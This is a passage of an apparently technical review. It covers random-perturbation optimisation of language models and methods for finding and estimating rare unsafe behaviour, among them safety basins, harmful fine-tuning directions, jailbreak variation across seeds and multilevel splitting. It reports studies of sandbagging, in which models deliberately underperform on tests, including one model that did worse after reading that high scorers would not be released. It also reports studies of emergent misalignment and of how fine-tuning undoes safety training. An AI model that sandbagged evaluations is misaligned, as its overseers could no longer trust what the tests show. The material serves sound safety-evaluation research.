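Before training, a Qwen model with 3 billion weights claimed to know the answer for 23% of the questions it got right and 15% of those it got wrong. After training, the shares were 71% and 31%. Park and colleagues measure the gap between the two shares with d′, which converts each share to a position on the normal curve and takes the difference. d′ rose from 0.29 to 1.02 in the Qwen model and also rose in the other four open models they trained.

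They argue that standard gradient methods struggle here because backpropagation cannot compute gradients across independent runs of the model. This overstates the difficulty, because reinforcement learning doesn't need the derivative of the reward. It can multiply the joint reward by the gradient of the log-probability of each reply and add the results. A score such as d′ itself, which can't be computed from a single question, would be a clearer case for evolution strategies, because each perturbed model can answer the whole set of questions before it is scored.

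### Guessing near pretrained weights

Gan and Isola removed the repeated steps altogether. They define solution density as the probability that a random perturbation improves a model's score by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P[s(θ + e) ≥ s(θ) + m].

Here θ is the vector of pretrained weights, s is the score on a task, and e contains independent normal random numbers with standard deviation σ. Solution density corresponds to the fraction of the search region that a basin fills in multi-start. With 5,000 guesses, the chance of at least one success is 99.3% if the density is one in 1,000, and 0.5% if it is one in a million.

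The density around Qwen2.5 models, measured with σ = 0.005, rose with model size. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share of perturbed models that matched or beat the original rose from 0% for the model with 0.5 billion weights to 64% for the one with 32 billion, and on Countdown it rose from 8% to 60%. These shares exaggerate the number of real improvements, because a perturbation that only swapped a few right and wrong answers would match or beat the original about half the time. The share that gained at least five points is better evidence, and it also rose steadily with model size.

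Part of the growth may come from larger models tolerating noise better. No perturbed copy of the smallest model performs as well as the original, so σ = 0.005 is probably large enough to damage it, and better solutions might exist closer to the original weights.

The success of random search depends on pretraining as well as network size. Gan and Isola trained a small network to continue simple curves and then randomly perturbed its weights. Without pretraining, none of the perturbed networks fitted a straight line well. After pretraining on several kinds of curve, some did. After pretraining on lines alone, the original network already fitted lines almost perfectly, and the perturbed networks all behaved alike. In language models, a perturbation that improved performance on one task often reduced it on others.

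Their search procedure, RandOpt, uses this density directly:

1. Draw 5,000 random perturbations, with σ equal to 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003.
2. Score each perturbed model on 200 training examples.
3. Keep the best 50.
4. For each new question, let all 50 answer and return the most common answer.

The vote is important partly because a single model can get the highest score by luck. If 5,000 models all had a true accuracy of 60% and made independent errors, the best of them would score about 73% on 200 examples. Real perturbed models share many errors, which reduces this effect.

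Gan and Isola compared the methods on seven tasks and six models with up to 8 billion weights, using the same amount of training computation. The table gives the results on Countdown for five of the models.

| Model | Original | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategy | Evolution strategy, 50 votes | RandOpt, 50 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1% | 14.8% | 13.0% | 14.9% | 11.2% | 8.4% |
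| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 6.7% | 27.0% | 27.5% | 44.2% | 39.7% | 52.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 35.3% | 32.6% | 55.6% | 61.9% | 58.4% |
| OLMo 3 Instruct, 7 billion | 64.8% | 69.0% | 68.5% | 71.0% | 75.6% | 85.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10.8% | 9.9% | 10.0% | 60.3% | 62.5% | 63.6% |

RandOpt beat GRPO in 32 of the 42 combinations of model and task, but it ran 50 models for every answer, while GRPO ran one. When the evolution strategy also had 50 votes, it beat RandOpt in 26 combinations and tied in one. Training a single model on the ensemble's answers can compress the ensemble into that model, using about 2% of the original training computation. For the Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, accuracy on GSM8K was 58.8% at the start, 76.4% with the ensemble, and 74.9% after compression.

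Some of the gain had little to do with reasoning. For the Qwen model with 3 billion weights, 19.0 points of the final accuracy on GSM8K came from problems that the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format. Another 12.3 points came from problems it had got wrong.

### The dispute over nearby experts

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (October 2026), Dufour, Gardès and colleagues reproduced the gains and then obtained them without changing any weights. A language model gives every possible next token a number, called a logit, which is higher for more likely tokens. They drew a random bias for each token in the vocabulary and added the same biases to the logits at every step and for every question. Each set of biases replaced one perturbed model, and the selection and voting were the same as in RandOpt.

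On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, trying 1,000 random sets of biases raised the accuracy of OLMo 3 Instruct from 63.3% to 81.3%. With weight perturbations, accuracy reached 74.7% in 1,000 tries and 80.7% in 5,000. When both methods had 5,000 tries, Dufour and colleagues found no significant difference in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. The biases did better in three of the remaining six and worse in the other three.

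Much of the gain didn't need selection either. When the unmodified OLMo model answered each question 50 times with random sampling, the most common answer was right 77.7% of the time on MATH-500. On Countdown, the same vote scored 92.1%, slightly above the 91.7% from 5,000 weight perturbations. Selection mattered more for weaker models, whose random answers were too often wrong for a vote to help.

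A high score after selection may not reflect skill at the task. On a test of classifying chemical reactions, perturbed versions of the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model chose the most common class 76% of the time. They scored 24.9%, well above the simple vote, but always choosing the most common class would have scored 31.9%.

Dufour and colleagues argue that a small weight perturbation acts mainly by shifting the logits. They tested this by replacing the perturbed model with a linear approximation, which reproduced 89.7% of the changes in the model's preferred token at σ = 0.001, 47% at σ = 0.004 and 25% at σ = 0.006. Their argument therefore applies fairly well to the smaller perturbations in RandOpt, but not to the density measurements, which used σ = 0.005.

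These results weaken the case that RandOpt succeeds by finding expert models. But solution density is still a measured property of the weights, and Dufour and colleagues do not rule out useful structure in them. A fixed set of logit biases is also equivalent to one extra layer of adjustable parameters at the end of the network, so their experiment shows that good settings are easy to find in that much smaller space too.

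A month later, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, offered an explanation that keeps the idea of nearby experts. They froze each model and trained only one vector per layer, which they added to the layer's output for every input. Over 18 models and 17 tasks, this raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%. LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method with about 200 times as many trained parameters, reached 74.5%. Since the added vectors are the same for every question, only the frozen weights can distinguish one question from another. They conclude that the ability was already present in the frozen model and that the added vectors only elicited it.

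On this account, a random perturbation produces an expert when it pushes the model into the region where the ability becomes active. The width of these regions was measured by rescaling and rotating the trained vectors. For nine behaviours, such as answering in a given language, half of the gain typically remained after a rotation of up to 50 degrees. If the account is correct, wider regions should contain more experts.

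To test this, they drew 300 weight perturbations for each model and task, kept the best 20, and counted those that still improved performance on new examples as experts. On GSM8K, they found experts in 12 of the 18 models, and on average 20% of the selected perturbations qualified. Results were much poorer for the nine behaviours, with only eight models having an expert for any of them. Across the 72 combinations of those eight models and nine behaviours, the rank correlation between region width and expert density was 0.43.

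That correlation supports the explanation but does not establish it. It leaves out the ten models in which the search found nothing, and a third property, such as how well a model already performs the behaviour, could affect both width and density. The search was also small, so it could easily miss rare experts. If one perturbation in 1,000 were an expert, 300 draws would include at least one only 26% of the time.

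### Escape or abundance?

The best apparent evidence of escape from a local minimum comes from the smallest Qwen model, where Qiu and colleagues found that GRPO stayed near zero while the evolution strategy reached 14.4%. They suggest that averaging over perturbed models smooths a jagged score, as it does on the Rastrigin function. But Gan and Isola got 13.0% from GRPO on the same model and task, so no local minimum kept gradient training from improving it. Near-zero scores can also stall reinforcement learning more simply, because if every sampled answer fails, all the scores are equal and there is nothing to reinforce.

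Theory doesn't settle whether evolution strategies can cross barriers between minima. Sarkar and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the strategy's update approaches the ordinary gradient if the perturbation scale σ shrinks faster than 1/√d as the number of weights d grows. The strategy would then be no better than gradient descent at crossing barriers. For 4 billion weights, 1/√d is about 0.000016, but Hoy and colleagues used a σ of 0.0015, so their perturbations could in principle reach across a barrier.

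The evolution strategy seems to have had no barrier to cross. Hoy and colleagues measured accuracy on the task along a straight line from the original model to the evolution strategy's solution, and found that it improved gradually. They also found no large drop in accuracy between the evolution strategy's solution and GRPO's. This second result adds little to the first, because GRPO's solution is so close to the original model that the two lines are almost the same. They tested only three points between the two solutions, so they could have missed a narrow barrier.

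RandOpt takes a single random step from the pretrained weights, with no later steps that could carry it from one basin to another. Its success, like that of the logit biases, is what one would expect if useful changes are common and small. The evidence therefore favours the abundance of useful changes over escape from a basin as the explanation, at least for the mathematics and reasoning tasks that dominate these studies.

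RandOpt achieved almost nothing on models without pretraining, and its gains levelled off as the number of guesses grew. Gan and Isola suggest that further progress may require searching farther from the pretrained weights, where good solutions could again be rare and more structured methods necessary. Even near the pretrained weights, Gröger and colleagues found no expert by guessing in any of the 18 models for the three behaviours with the narrowest regions.

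## What it means to search a trained model for unsafe behaviour

The searches in the last section changed a model's weights to improve its score on a task. An evaluator looking for unsafe behaviour usually has a finished model and wants to know whether it ever does a specific thing it shouldn't, such as giving dangerous instructions. The failure may be very rare. Whether global search helps find it depends on which function the evaluator searches and what they can vary.

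### Training loss and severity score

A language model's training loss is an average over a very large number of tokens, so a rare failure can have little effect on it. Suppose one training example in a million calls for a refusal and the model complies instead, which adds 10 to the loss on that example. Correcting the failure would lower the average loss by 0.00001. In the tests described earlier, changing the random seed of a small language model changed its training loss by more than 1,000 times that amount. If nothing in the training data resembles the input that triggers the failure, correcting it may not change the training loss at all.

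Even a model at the global minimum of the training loss could have a rare unsafe behaviour, and further training on the same data might not remove it. Finding such a behaviour therefore doesn't show that training stopped in a poor local minimum.

Training changes the weights to make the loss small, whereas the evaluator normally keeps the weights fixed and searches for an input x and a response y that make a severity score s(x, y) large. The score measures how close the response y to the input x comes to a specified unsafe behaviour. A graded score might run from 0 for a clear refusal to 1 for full compliance, while a pass/fail score is either 0 or 1.

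Averaging the severity over many prompts and responses turns it back into a function of the weights. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) uses such an average, with higher values for safer responses, to find the weights that affect safety most. The paper uses it instead of the usual training loss, as a more direct measure of safety.

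### Four search spaces

An evaluator can look for high severity in four places, and a failure has a different meaning in each.

| What varies | What stays fixed | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Weights | The model can fail on this input |
| Sampled outputs | Weights and input | The model fails on this input some of the time |
| Weights near the trained ones | Set of test prompts | A slightly altered model fails |
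| Separate training runs | Data, training method and test prompts | The same training can produce a model that fails |

The space of inputs is too large to check completely. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ strings of 20 tokens. The worst behaviour that an input search finds is therefore only a lower bound on the worst that the model can do (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*).

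The outputs sampled from a prompt are a separate space to search, because a language model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities. The same prompt could produce 9,999 refusals and one harmful answer.

A failure that appears only after someone alters the weights is not a failure of the original model. It still matters when the weights are public, because users can fine-tune the model. Che and colleagues also recommend altering the weights as a stress test, much as engineers design buildings to withstand greater loads than they expect.

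Developers usually release one trained model, so other training runs are mainly useful for learning about the data and the training method. If every run has the same failure, the data or the method is probably the cause. If only some runs have it, testing one model can't show how likely the next one is to have it.

### The argument for exploring widely

The case for carrying over the trade-off between exploration and cost rests on five premises, each of which could be false.

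1. Failures lie where local search from ordinary cases does not reach. This is false if small changes to ordinary prompts, or a few gradient steps from the trained weights, are enough to produce failures.
2. A graded score guides the search. This is false if the severity stays at zero until the model fails completely, like the flat golf course with tiny holes that Machta studied.
3. Information from one sample helps to place the next. This is false if failures are scattered without a pattern, so that a high score at one point says nothing about where else to look.
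4. The evaluator wants to find one failure. This is false if the aim is to learn how often the failure occurs in ordinary use.
5. The evaluator can afford the evaluations. This is false if each one requires an expert's judgement, a long task or a new training run.

If local search already finds the failures, searching more widely wastes computation. If scores and earlier samples give no guidance about where to look next, a particle swarm or an evolution strategy has no advantage over independent random sampling. An evaluator who wants to know how often failures occur needs the estimation methods in the next section.

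A premise can also hold in one search space and fail in another. For inputs, *Manifold of Failure* (2026) used a graded score to map where three models misbehave. Llama-3-8B had high scores across much of the map, GPT-OSS-20B was vulnerable in 64.3% of the explored cells, and GPT-5-Mini had no region that counted as a failure basin. Failures that fill whole regions help a search that learns from earlier samples, but the differences between the maps suggest that what works on one model may not work on another. For weights and training runs, there is more direct evidence on whether local search misses failures and whether one sample helps choose the next.

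### Safety basins

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) added random changes to the weights of four safety-trained models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They scaled the changes to the size of the weights in each layer, then gave each altered model 80 harmful requests. After small changes, the models refused about as often as before, but beyond a certain size of change, refusals abruptly fell to almost none. They called the region of weights in which safety holds a safety basin.

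A response counted as a refusal if it contained certain phrases, so a model that produced nonsense would also have counted as unsafe. This probably doesn't explain the drop, since the altered models reportedly still wrote fluently when they complied with most requests.

The size of the basin, which a test of the original weights alone cannot measure, differed between models that looked almost equally safe. On a larger set of 520 harmful requests, the four unaltered models complied with between 0.19% and 2.5% of them. To compare the basins, Peng and colleagues proposed the VISAGE score, which averages how far the compliance rate stays below 100% as the weights change in random directions. LLaMA3-8B had the highest score and Vicuna-7B the lowest.

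If the refusal rate is the same in every direction inside a safety basin, a sample doesn't show where the edge is. Chen and colleagues found that a graded score based on the model's probabilities changes smoothly inside such regions, so it could guide a search when a pass/fail score does not change.

Later work confirmed the sharp boundary and showed that ordinary training can move it. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 harmless instruction-following examples and measured the basin in 100 random directions. Choosing the examples with the largest gradients lowered the VISAGE score from 78.5 to 48.8 and raised harmful compliance from 2.1% to 18.4%. Choosing examples with medium-sized gradients lowered the score only to 65.5 and raised harmful compliance to 5.8%. Many of the damaging examples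 were simple tasks with very short answers, unlike the long answers the model had learned to give.

### Why random changes miss a harmful direction

Chen and colleagues found a direction that quickly destroyed safety in a model that tolerated almost every random change. A random change moves the weights very little along such a direction because it is spread over so many others. A random vector of length 1 has n components, one for each weight, and their squares add up to 1. By symmetry, the square of its component along any chosen direction averages 1/n, so the component is typically about 1/√n. Its average absolute value is √(2/(πn)), a formula that Peng and colleagues use to show that two random directions are nearly at right angles. For 7 billion weights, this is about 0.0000095.

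Trying more random directions hardly helps, because the chance that any one of them has a component of even 0.01 along the harmful direction is about one in 10^152,000.

The result changes if many directions produce the behaviour. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the harmful directions fill a d-dimensional space, the random vector's squared component in that space is about d/n. The table applies this to a model with 7 billion weights. The last column gives the distance moved within the harmful space when every weight changes at random by about 0.01.

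| Independent harmful directions | Component of a random unit vector | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000012 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.00038 | 0.3 |
| 1 million | 0.012 | 10 |
| 70 million | 0.1 | 84 |

If the behaviour appears after a movement of 1 anywhere in the harmful space, random changes of this size practically never produce it when there are 1,000 harmful directions, and almost always do when there are a million. The transition happens at about 10,000 directions. Whether random search over weights works therefore depends on the number of harmful directions, which the evaluator seldom knows in advance.

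### Fine-tuning reaches what noise misses

Real training moves a model's weights in particular directions, not random ones. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared two such directions in Llama-2-7B. The alignment direction runs from the original model's weights to those of its safety-trained version, and the harmful direction comes from fine-tuning the safety-trained model on harmful examples. The model stayed safe over a much greater distance along the alignment direction than along the harmful one, so they described the safety basin as narrow.

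Their experiments also support the conclusion that some directions at right angles to the alignment direction are dangerous, including the ones that harmful fine-tuning takes. Their broader conclusion, that movement at right angles quickly destroys safety, goes too far. Nearly every random direction is almost at right angles to the alignment direction, and Peng and colleagues found random directions safe over a considerable distance.

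Fine-tuning on harmless data can move a model in a harmful direction, even if training starts out at right angles to that direction. Springer and colleagues explain this with an argument about curvature. In a simplified version, there is one ordinary direction u and one safety-sensitive direction v, and the fine-tuning loss is −u − cuv, where c is a constant. At the starting point (0, 0), the loss slopes only along u. After a short time t, descent has moved u to about t, the slope along v has grown to about ct in size, and v has reached about ct²/2. If the damage to safety is proportional to v², it grows with t⁴, so training for twice as long does 16 times as much damage.

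Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this result for the early part of training. The proof assumes that safety depends on a small number of sharply curved directions and that the fine-tuning loss bends the training path towards them. Their experiments on two small models support the first assumption. They did not test the second directly because the calculation takes too much computation for models of this size, so the fourth-power law remains a prediction. A simpler measure, the overlap between the weight changes and the sensitive directions, mostly distinguished damaging datasets from harmless ones when the researchers trained all the weights, but not reliably when they used LoRA.

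Deliberate search finds unsafe behaviour faster than random sampling. Che and colleagues used eight methods to train models to suppress hazardous biological knowledge, and found that fine-tuning could restore much of it within 16 steps. Fine-tuning usually recovered more than the best of five input searches. The premise that local search can't reach failures is therefore false for weights, at least when the evaluator has gradients and examples of what to look for. Random sampling misses the failure because few directions in weight space lead to it, and the gradient identifies one. The search doesn't have to cross a barrier between basins, so the evaluator doesn't need simulated annealing or a swarm method, which are meant for crossing such barriers.

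Successful fine-tuning does not prove that the model already had a behaviour, because the fine-tuning may have taught it. Che and colleagues partly address this by fine-tuning some models on harmless text, which also weakened the suppression. They suggest using the success of fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what undiscovered prompts might achieve, because it correlated across their models with the success of the prompts they tried. The estimate is not guaranteed to hold, since a new kind of prompt could do better than any of those.

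### When random noise is enough

Some hidden behaviour is easy to find by randomly changing a model's weights. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, studied sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. They created most of their cases by instructing models to answer wrongly or by training them to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. They then added random noise to the weights, using five noise vectors at many strengths, and kept the best score.

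With noise, the best score of a sandbagging model was between 1.18 and 10.3 times its score without noise. Keeping the best of many attempts inflates this ratio, but the same procedure never raised an ordinary model's score by more than about 14%. The largest ratio came from Phi-3-medium on school science questions, nearly all of which it had been getting wrong on purpose. In a more natural case, Mistral Large was asked to do its best but came across a note that a model with a high score would not be released. Noise raised its score by about 52%, compared with 8% when the note warned about low scores instead.

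Noise exposes sandbagging here because the model can already answer correctly, and any change that disrupts the underperformance while leaving that ability intact will reveal it. Many directions apparently do this, so the solution density is high. Refusal of harmful requests, however, survived small random changes in all the models that Peng and colleagues tested. An evaluator therefore can't assume that noise will expose another hidden behaviour just because it exposed sandbagging.

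Even if a model had a handful of harmful directions, they would be far too few for random changes to find. Fine-tuning a model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Earlier work suggested that different bad datasets all push the model's internal activations in nearly the same direction. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found exceptions in two models with 32 billion weights. The directions from code datasets had little similarity to those from advice datasets, and sometimes pointed partly the opposite way. This shows that several directions can lead to similar behaviour, but they are directions in activations rather than weights.

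### Different seeds, different failures

Models whose training differs only in the random seed usually reach almost the same loss, but they can behave differently on unusual inputs, because the training data may not determine what a model should do there. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on ordinary test data. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their seed. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones.

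Language models show a similar pattern. Fehlauer and colleagues found that models trained from different seeds agree more closely on frequent tokens than on infrequent ones. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, some models learned to handle the longer numbers and others mostly failed, with few in between. The split remained when accuracy was replaced with a continuous measure of error, so it was not caused by pass/fail scoring. The share of successful seeds rose with model size. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) links such sudden successes, in models with up to 410 million parameters, to the moment a run learns the attention pattern the task needs.

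*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about safety. A jailbreak is a prompt that wraps a harmful request in text meant to overcome a model's refusal. Chang and colleagues started with 75 models of 1 billion parameters each, pretrained on 25 different datasets with three seeds per dataset. They safety-trained each model in two separate runs, using the same examples in a different order. Each of the resulting 150 models answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and Chang and colleagues compared pairs of models by how often each one complied with each prompt.

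| What two models share | Correlation across prompts | Chance that a prompt that reliably breaks one also reliably breaks the other |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same data, but a different pretraining seed | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither the data nor the pretraining run | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Changing the seed therefore affected which prompts worked much more than changing the data did. The dataset had the largest effect on how often a model complied overall, accounting for about half of the variation between models.

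Repeating only the safety training produces a model that fails on nearly the same prompts, so an evaluator who searches locally by testing such close variants will miss failures that appear in a new pretraining run. Most of the training method's failures are still visible from one run, since a correlation of 0.811 means that one model's results account for about two thirds of the variation in another's.

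Which attack works best is less consistent across models. Chang and colleagues compared 91 templates, each usable with many requests. The best template for one model was also the best for another in 67% of pairs of models from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs with different seeds. So earlier results are a good guide to which prompts to try on a new model, but not to which will work best.

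Seed numbers don't help a swarm or an evolution strategy choose which seed to try next, because seed 43 is no closer to seed 42 than to seed 9,000 in any useful sense. Chang and colleagues looked for structure by training models that shared only their initial weights or only the order of their data, but neither made the models' failures detectably more similar. Even repeating a run with the same seed gave a correlation of only 0.844, because small differences in processor arithmetic build up during training. Independent repeats, as in multi-start, are the only sensible way to search this space.

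The failures in this study were also common. After correction for errors by the automatic judge, the models complied with about 28% of the jailbreak prompts. A failure that occurs once in a million responses might depend on the seed more strongly, or less. The largest models had only 1 billion parameters, and the results may not hold for much larger ones.

Some unsafe behaviour follows the training loss closely, so there is little for a search over training runs to find. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 32 billion parameters on risky financial advice and looked for alternative local minima with less misalignment on other topics. They tried different learning-rate schedules, including some that repeatedly raised the rate, much as reheating raises the temperature in simulated annealing. No run was clearly better aligned at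 an equal or lower training loss. In most of their other experiments, models that fitted the bad advice more closely also became more misaligned. The data itself taught the behaviour, so it was neither rare nor specific to one run.

Even where seeds do matter, few evaluators have the compute to search over them. If one pretraining run in ten produced a model with a particular failure, an evaluator would need 22 runs for a 90% chance of seeing it at least once. Chang and colleagues cite a study in which each run of a model with 7 billion parameters took about 15,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor. Training 22 such models would take about 330,000 processor hours, not including the time to test them.

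## Finding a rare failure and estimating how often it occurs

Most evaluators search the inputs and outputs of a finished model because repeated training takes so much computation. Some want to find an example of a failure, and others want to estimate how often it occurs in use, which is harder.

### Searching for one example

A gradient-guided search uses the model's weights to estimate which changes to a prompt would raise the severity score. An evolutionary search keeps the highest-scoring prompts and varies them. It needs only the scores, so it also works on models that outsiders can reach only through an online service. A diversity-preserving search stores the best prompt of each kind, such as one for every combination of topic and style, which stops variants of one successful prompt from replacing all the others.

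The choice depends on what access the evaluator has and what the examples are for. A gradient gives information about every position in the prompt at once, but it only roughly predicts the effect of swapping a token, because text changes in whole tokens. A search that maintains diversity uses evaluations on kinds of prompt that may never succeed, which is wasteful for someone who needs a single example but useful for a developer who wants to know what to repair. There is little evidence for a general ranking of the three methods, and the differences between models in *Manifold of Failure* suggest that a ranking based on one model may not hold for another.

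All three also assume that a graded score guides the search. Some of the evidence on this comes from searches over outputs. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, looked for ways to make a model produce specified rare outputs more often. In some cases, gradients through the model worked where a random walk guided by the score and a method that reinforced the best outputs seen so far both failed, although those two methods also had an informative score. But Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that searches over random input strings, including one guided by gradients, often failed to find any input that produced the rarest outputs.

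Sometimes an evaluator can find failures by repeating the same request. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five safety-trained models 313 plainly harmful requests, without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it complied with 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful response. For OLMo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. A failure that occurs on average once in 5,000 responses has an 86% chance of appearing at least once in 10,000.

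These shares depend heavily on the judge, a language model that graded the responses. If it wrongly flagged one response in 10,000, it would flag at least one response to 63% of the requests even if the model never complied. Its false-alarm rate on OLMo's responses must have averaged at most about one in 50,000, because otherwise it would have flagged responses to more than 17.9% of the requests. The rate could have been higher for another model.

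### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a search tries 10,000 prompts and 100 of them cause the failure. The 1% rate applies only to the search's prompts, and users would send very different ones. To estimate how often the failure occurs, an evaluator has to first choose a probability distribution, either over inputs or over responses to a fixed input, and then account for any difference between that distribution and the one actually sampled.

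The simplest method is to draw n independent samples from that distribution and count the failures. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

An evaluator who sees no failures in n trials can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 clean trials, the bound is one in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes three million clean trials. Even that might not be reassuring for a widely used model, because a failure that occurs once in a million responses would occur 1,000 times in a billion.

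The trials must also be independent, and repeated answers to the same prompt are not independent trials of how a model behaves across prompts. Suppose a model always fails on 2% of prompts and never on the rest. An evaluator who samples 100 prompts and collects 100 answers to each has a 13% chance of seeing no failures. In that case, treating the answers as 10,000 independent trials would give an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate, far below the true 2%.

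Real models vary this much between prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make the requests better at eliciting harm. The estimated chance of a harmful response often changed by several orders of magnitude between wordings. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst rewording. Even a very large number of harmless responses to one wording is therefore weak evidence that the model will respond safely to another.

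### Multilevel splitting

Direct sampling needs many hits for an accurate estimate. With k hits, the typical relative error is about 1/√k, so an error of 10% takes about 100 hits, or 100 million samples when the rate is one in a million. Multilevel splitting avoids this by breaking the rare event into a series of more common ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use a version that Au and Beck published in 2001 for engineering reliability:

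1. Draw 1,000 inputs at random from the chosen distribution and score the model's response to each.
2. Set a threshold that the best 100 reach.
3. Starting from each of those 100, make nine more inputs through a chain of small random changes. Reject any change that takes the score below the threshold, and accept the others at rates that preserve the original distribution.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new set of 1,000, until at least 100 inputs reach the target severity.
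5. Multiply together a factor of 0.1 for each threshold passed and the fraction of the last set that reaches the target.

The acceptance rates in step 3 make the result a probability. Suppose a number drawn from a standard normal distribution describes part of the input. Step 3 accepts a change from 1 to 2 with probability exp(−1.5), or 22%, because values near 2 are 22% as common as values near 1. Without this rule, the inputs would drift towards unusual ones, and the fraction passing the next threshold would no longer describe the original distribution.

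For a failure with a probability of 10⁻⁶, the calculation needs six factors of 0.1. The first set takes 1,000 evaluations and the next five take 900 each, for a total of 5,500. In the ideal case, where all the samples in a set are independent, each factor has a relative variance of 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. The six variances sum to 0.054, so the typical relative error is √0.054, or 23%. Direct sampling with 5,500 evaluations would produce an average of 0.0055 failures, and more than 99% of the time it would produce none. It would need about 18.5 million evaluations to reach the same relative error.

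The real error is larger, because the inputs in each chain resemble each other. If nearly all changes are rejected, a set of 1,000 may contain little more than 100 different inputs.

Splitting resembles the optimizers described earlier. Raising the threshold is like lowering the temperature in simulated annealing, since both restrict the walk to more extreme points in stages, and copying the best inputs is like selection in an evolution strategy. Unlike those methods, splitting also records what fraction of the original distribution reached the good points, which is needed to estimate a probability. It moves more slowly as a result, because it can't jump to wherever the scores look best.

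It also has their weaknesses. Suppose a model has two kinds of failure, and the inputs that lead to one kind score poorly at first. Early thresholds will usually remove all of those inputs, so the final estimate will cover only the other kind. An ideal splitting method with fixed thresholds is still right on average over many runs, because the few runs in which some of those inputs survive give much higher estimates. But a single run will probably give an estimate that is too low.

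Whether 5,500 evaluations are practical depends on the task. At five minutes each, expert judgements would take about 458 hours. If each evaluation is a two-hour task for an AI agent, the total is 11,000 hours of running time. Direct samples can all run at once, but the inputs in a chain have to come one after another, so the search takes at least 46 rounds, or nearly four days, however many machines are used.

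### Rare tokens in small transformers

Wu and Hilton set out the problem of estimating how often a rare event occurs in language models in 2025. As Parulekar and Liu describe it, the input is a string of random, independent tokens, and the event is that a specified token becomes the model's most likely next token. This event is very different from a safety failure, but researchers can check the estimates by running the model on billions of strings.

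Wu and Hilton tried two kinds of method. The first searched for inputs that favoured the target token, then reweighted them to correct for the search. The second used the network's activations (its internal numerical values) just before the final layer. It split each activation into a part that pointed towards the target token and a remainder, then combined every such part with every remainder. A thousand real activations gave a million artificial ones, some of which might produce the target. The second method assumes that the two parts are independent, which is not generally true.

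Parulekar and Liu replaced this recombination with multilevel splitting on the activations. Their score is the margin between the target token's logit and the highest other logit, which is graded everywhere, so the premise about the score holds by construction. They tested the methods on transformers with one, two and four layers, for target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The input searches often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens. Recombination avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Splitting came closer to the truth on average but had larger errors in both directions.

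The best method depended on how the comparison penalised underestimates. One measure, the Itakura–Saito loss, is r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7. Recombination did better on this measure because it usually overestimated. When overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, splitting did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and about the same on the two-layer model. Someone deciding whether to release a model might prefer an estimate that is too high, but a bias that varies from case to case would be a problem for someone comparing two models.

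The Itakura–Saito loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton first corrected each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which an evaluator of a real model would not have. Parulekar and Liu avoid this correction by using a loss that stays finite at zero. Their reference values are uncertain for the rarest tokens. At a probability of 10⁻⁹, about 4.3 billion random inputs give around four hits, so the typical error is 48%.

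Another weakness of the activation methods is that they sample from an approximate distribution of activations, so some of the extreme activations they count may not correspond to any possible input. The models tested were also tiny by current standards, so it is unclear whether the approximation would work in large ones.

### RareTrap and runaway responses

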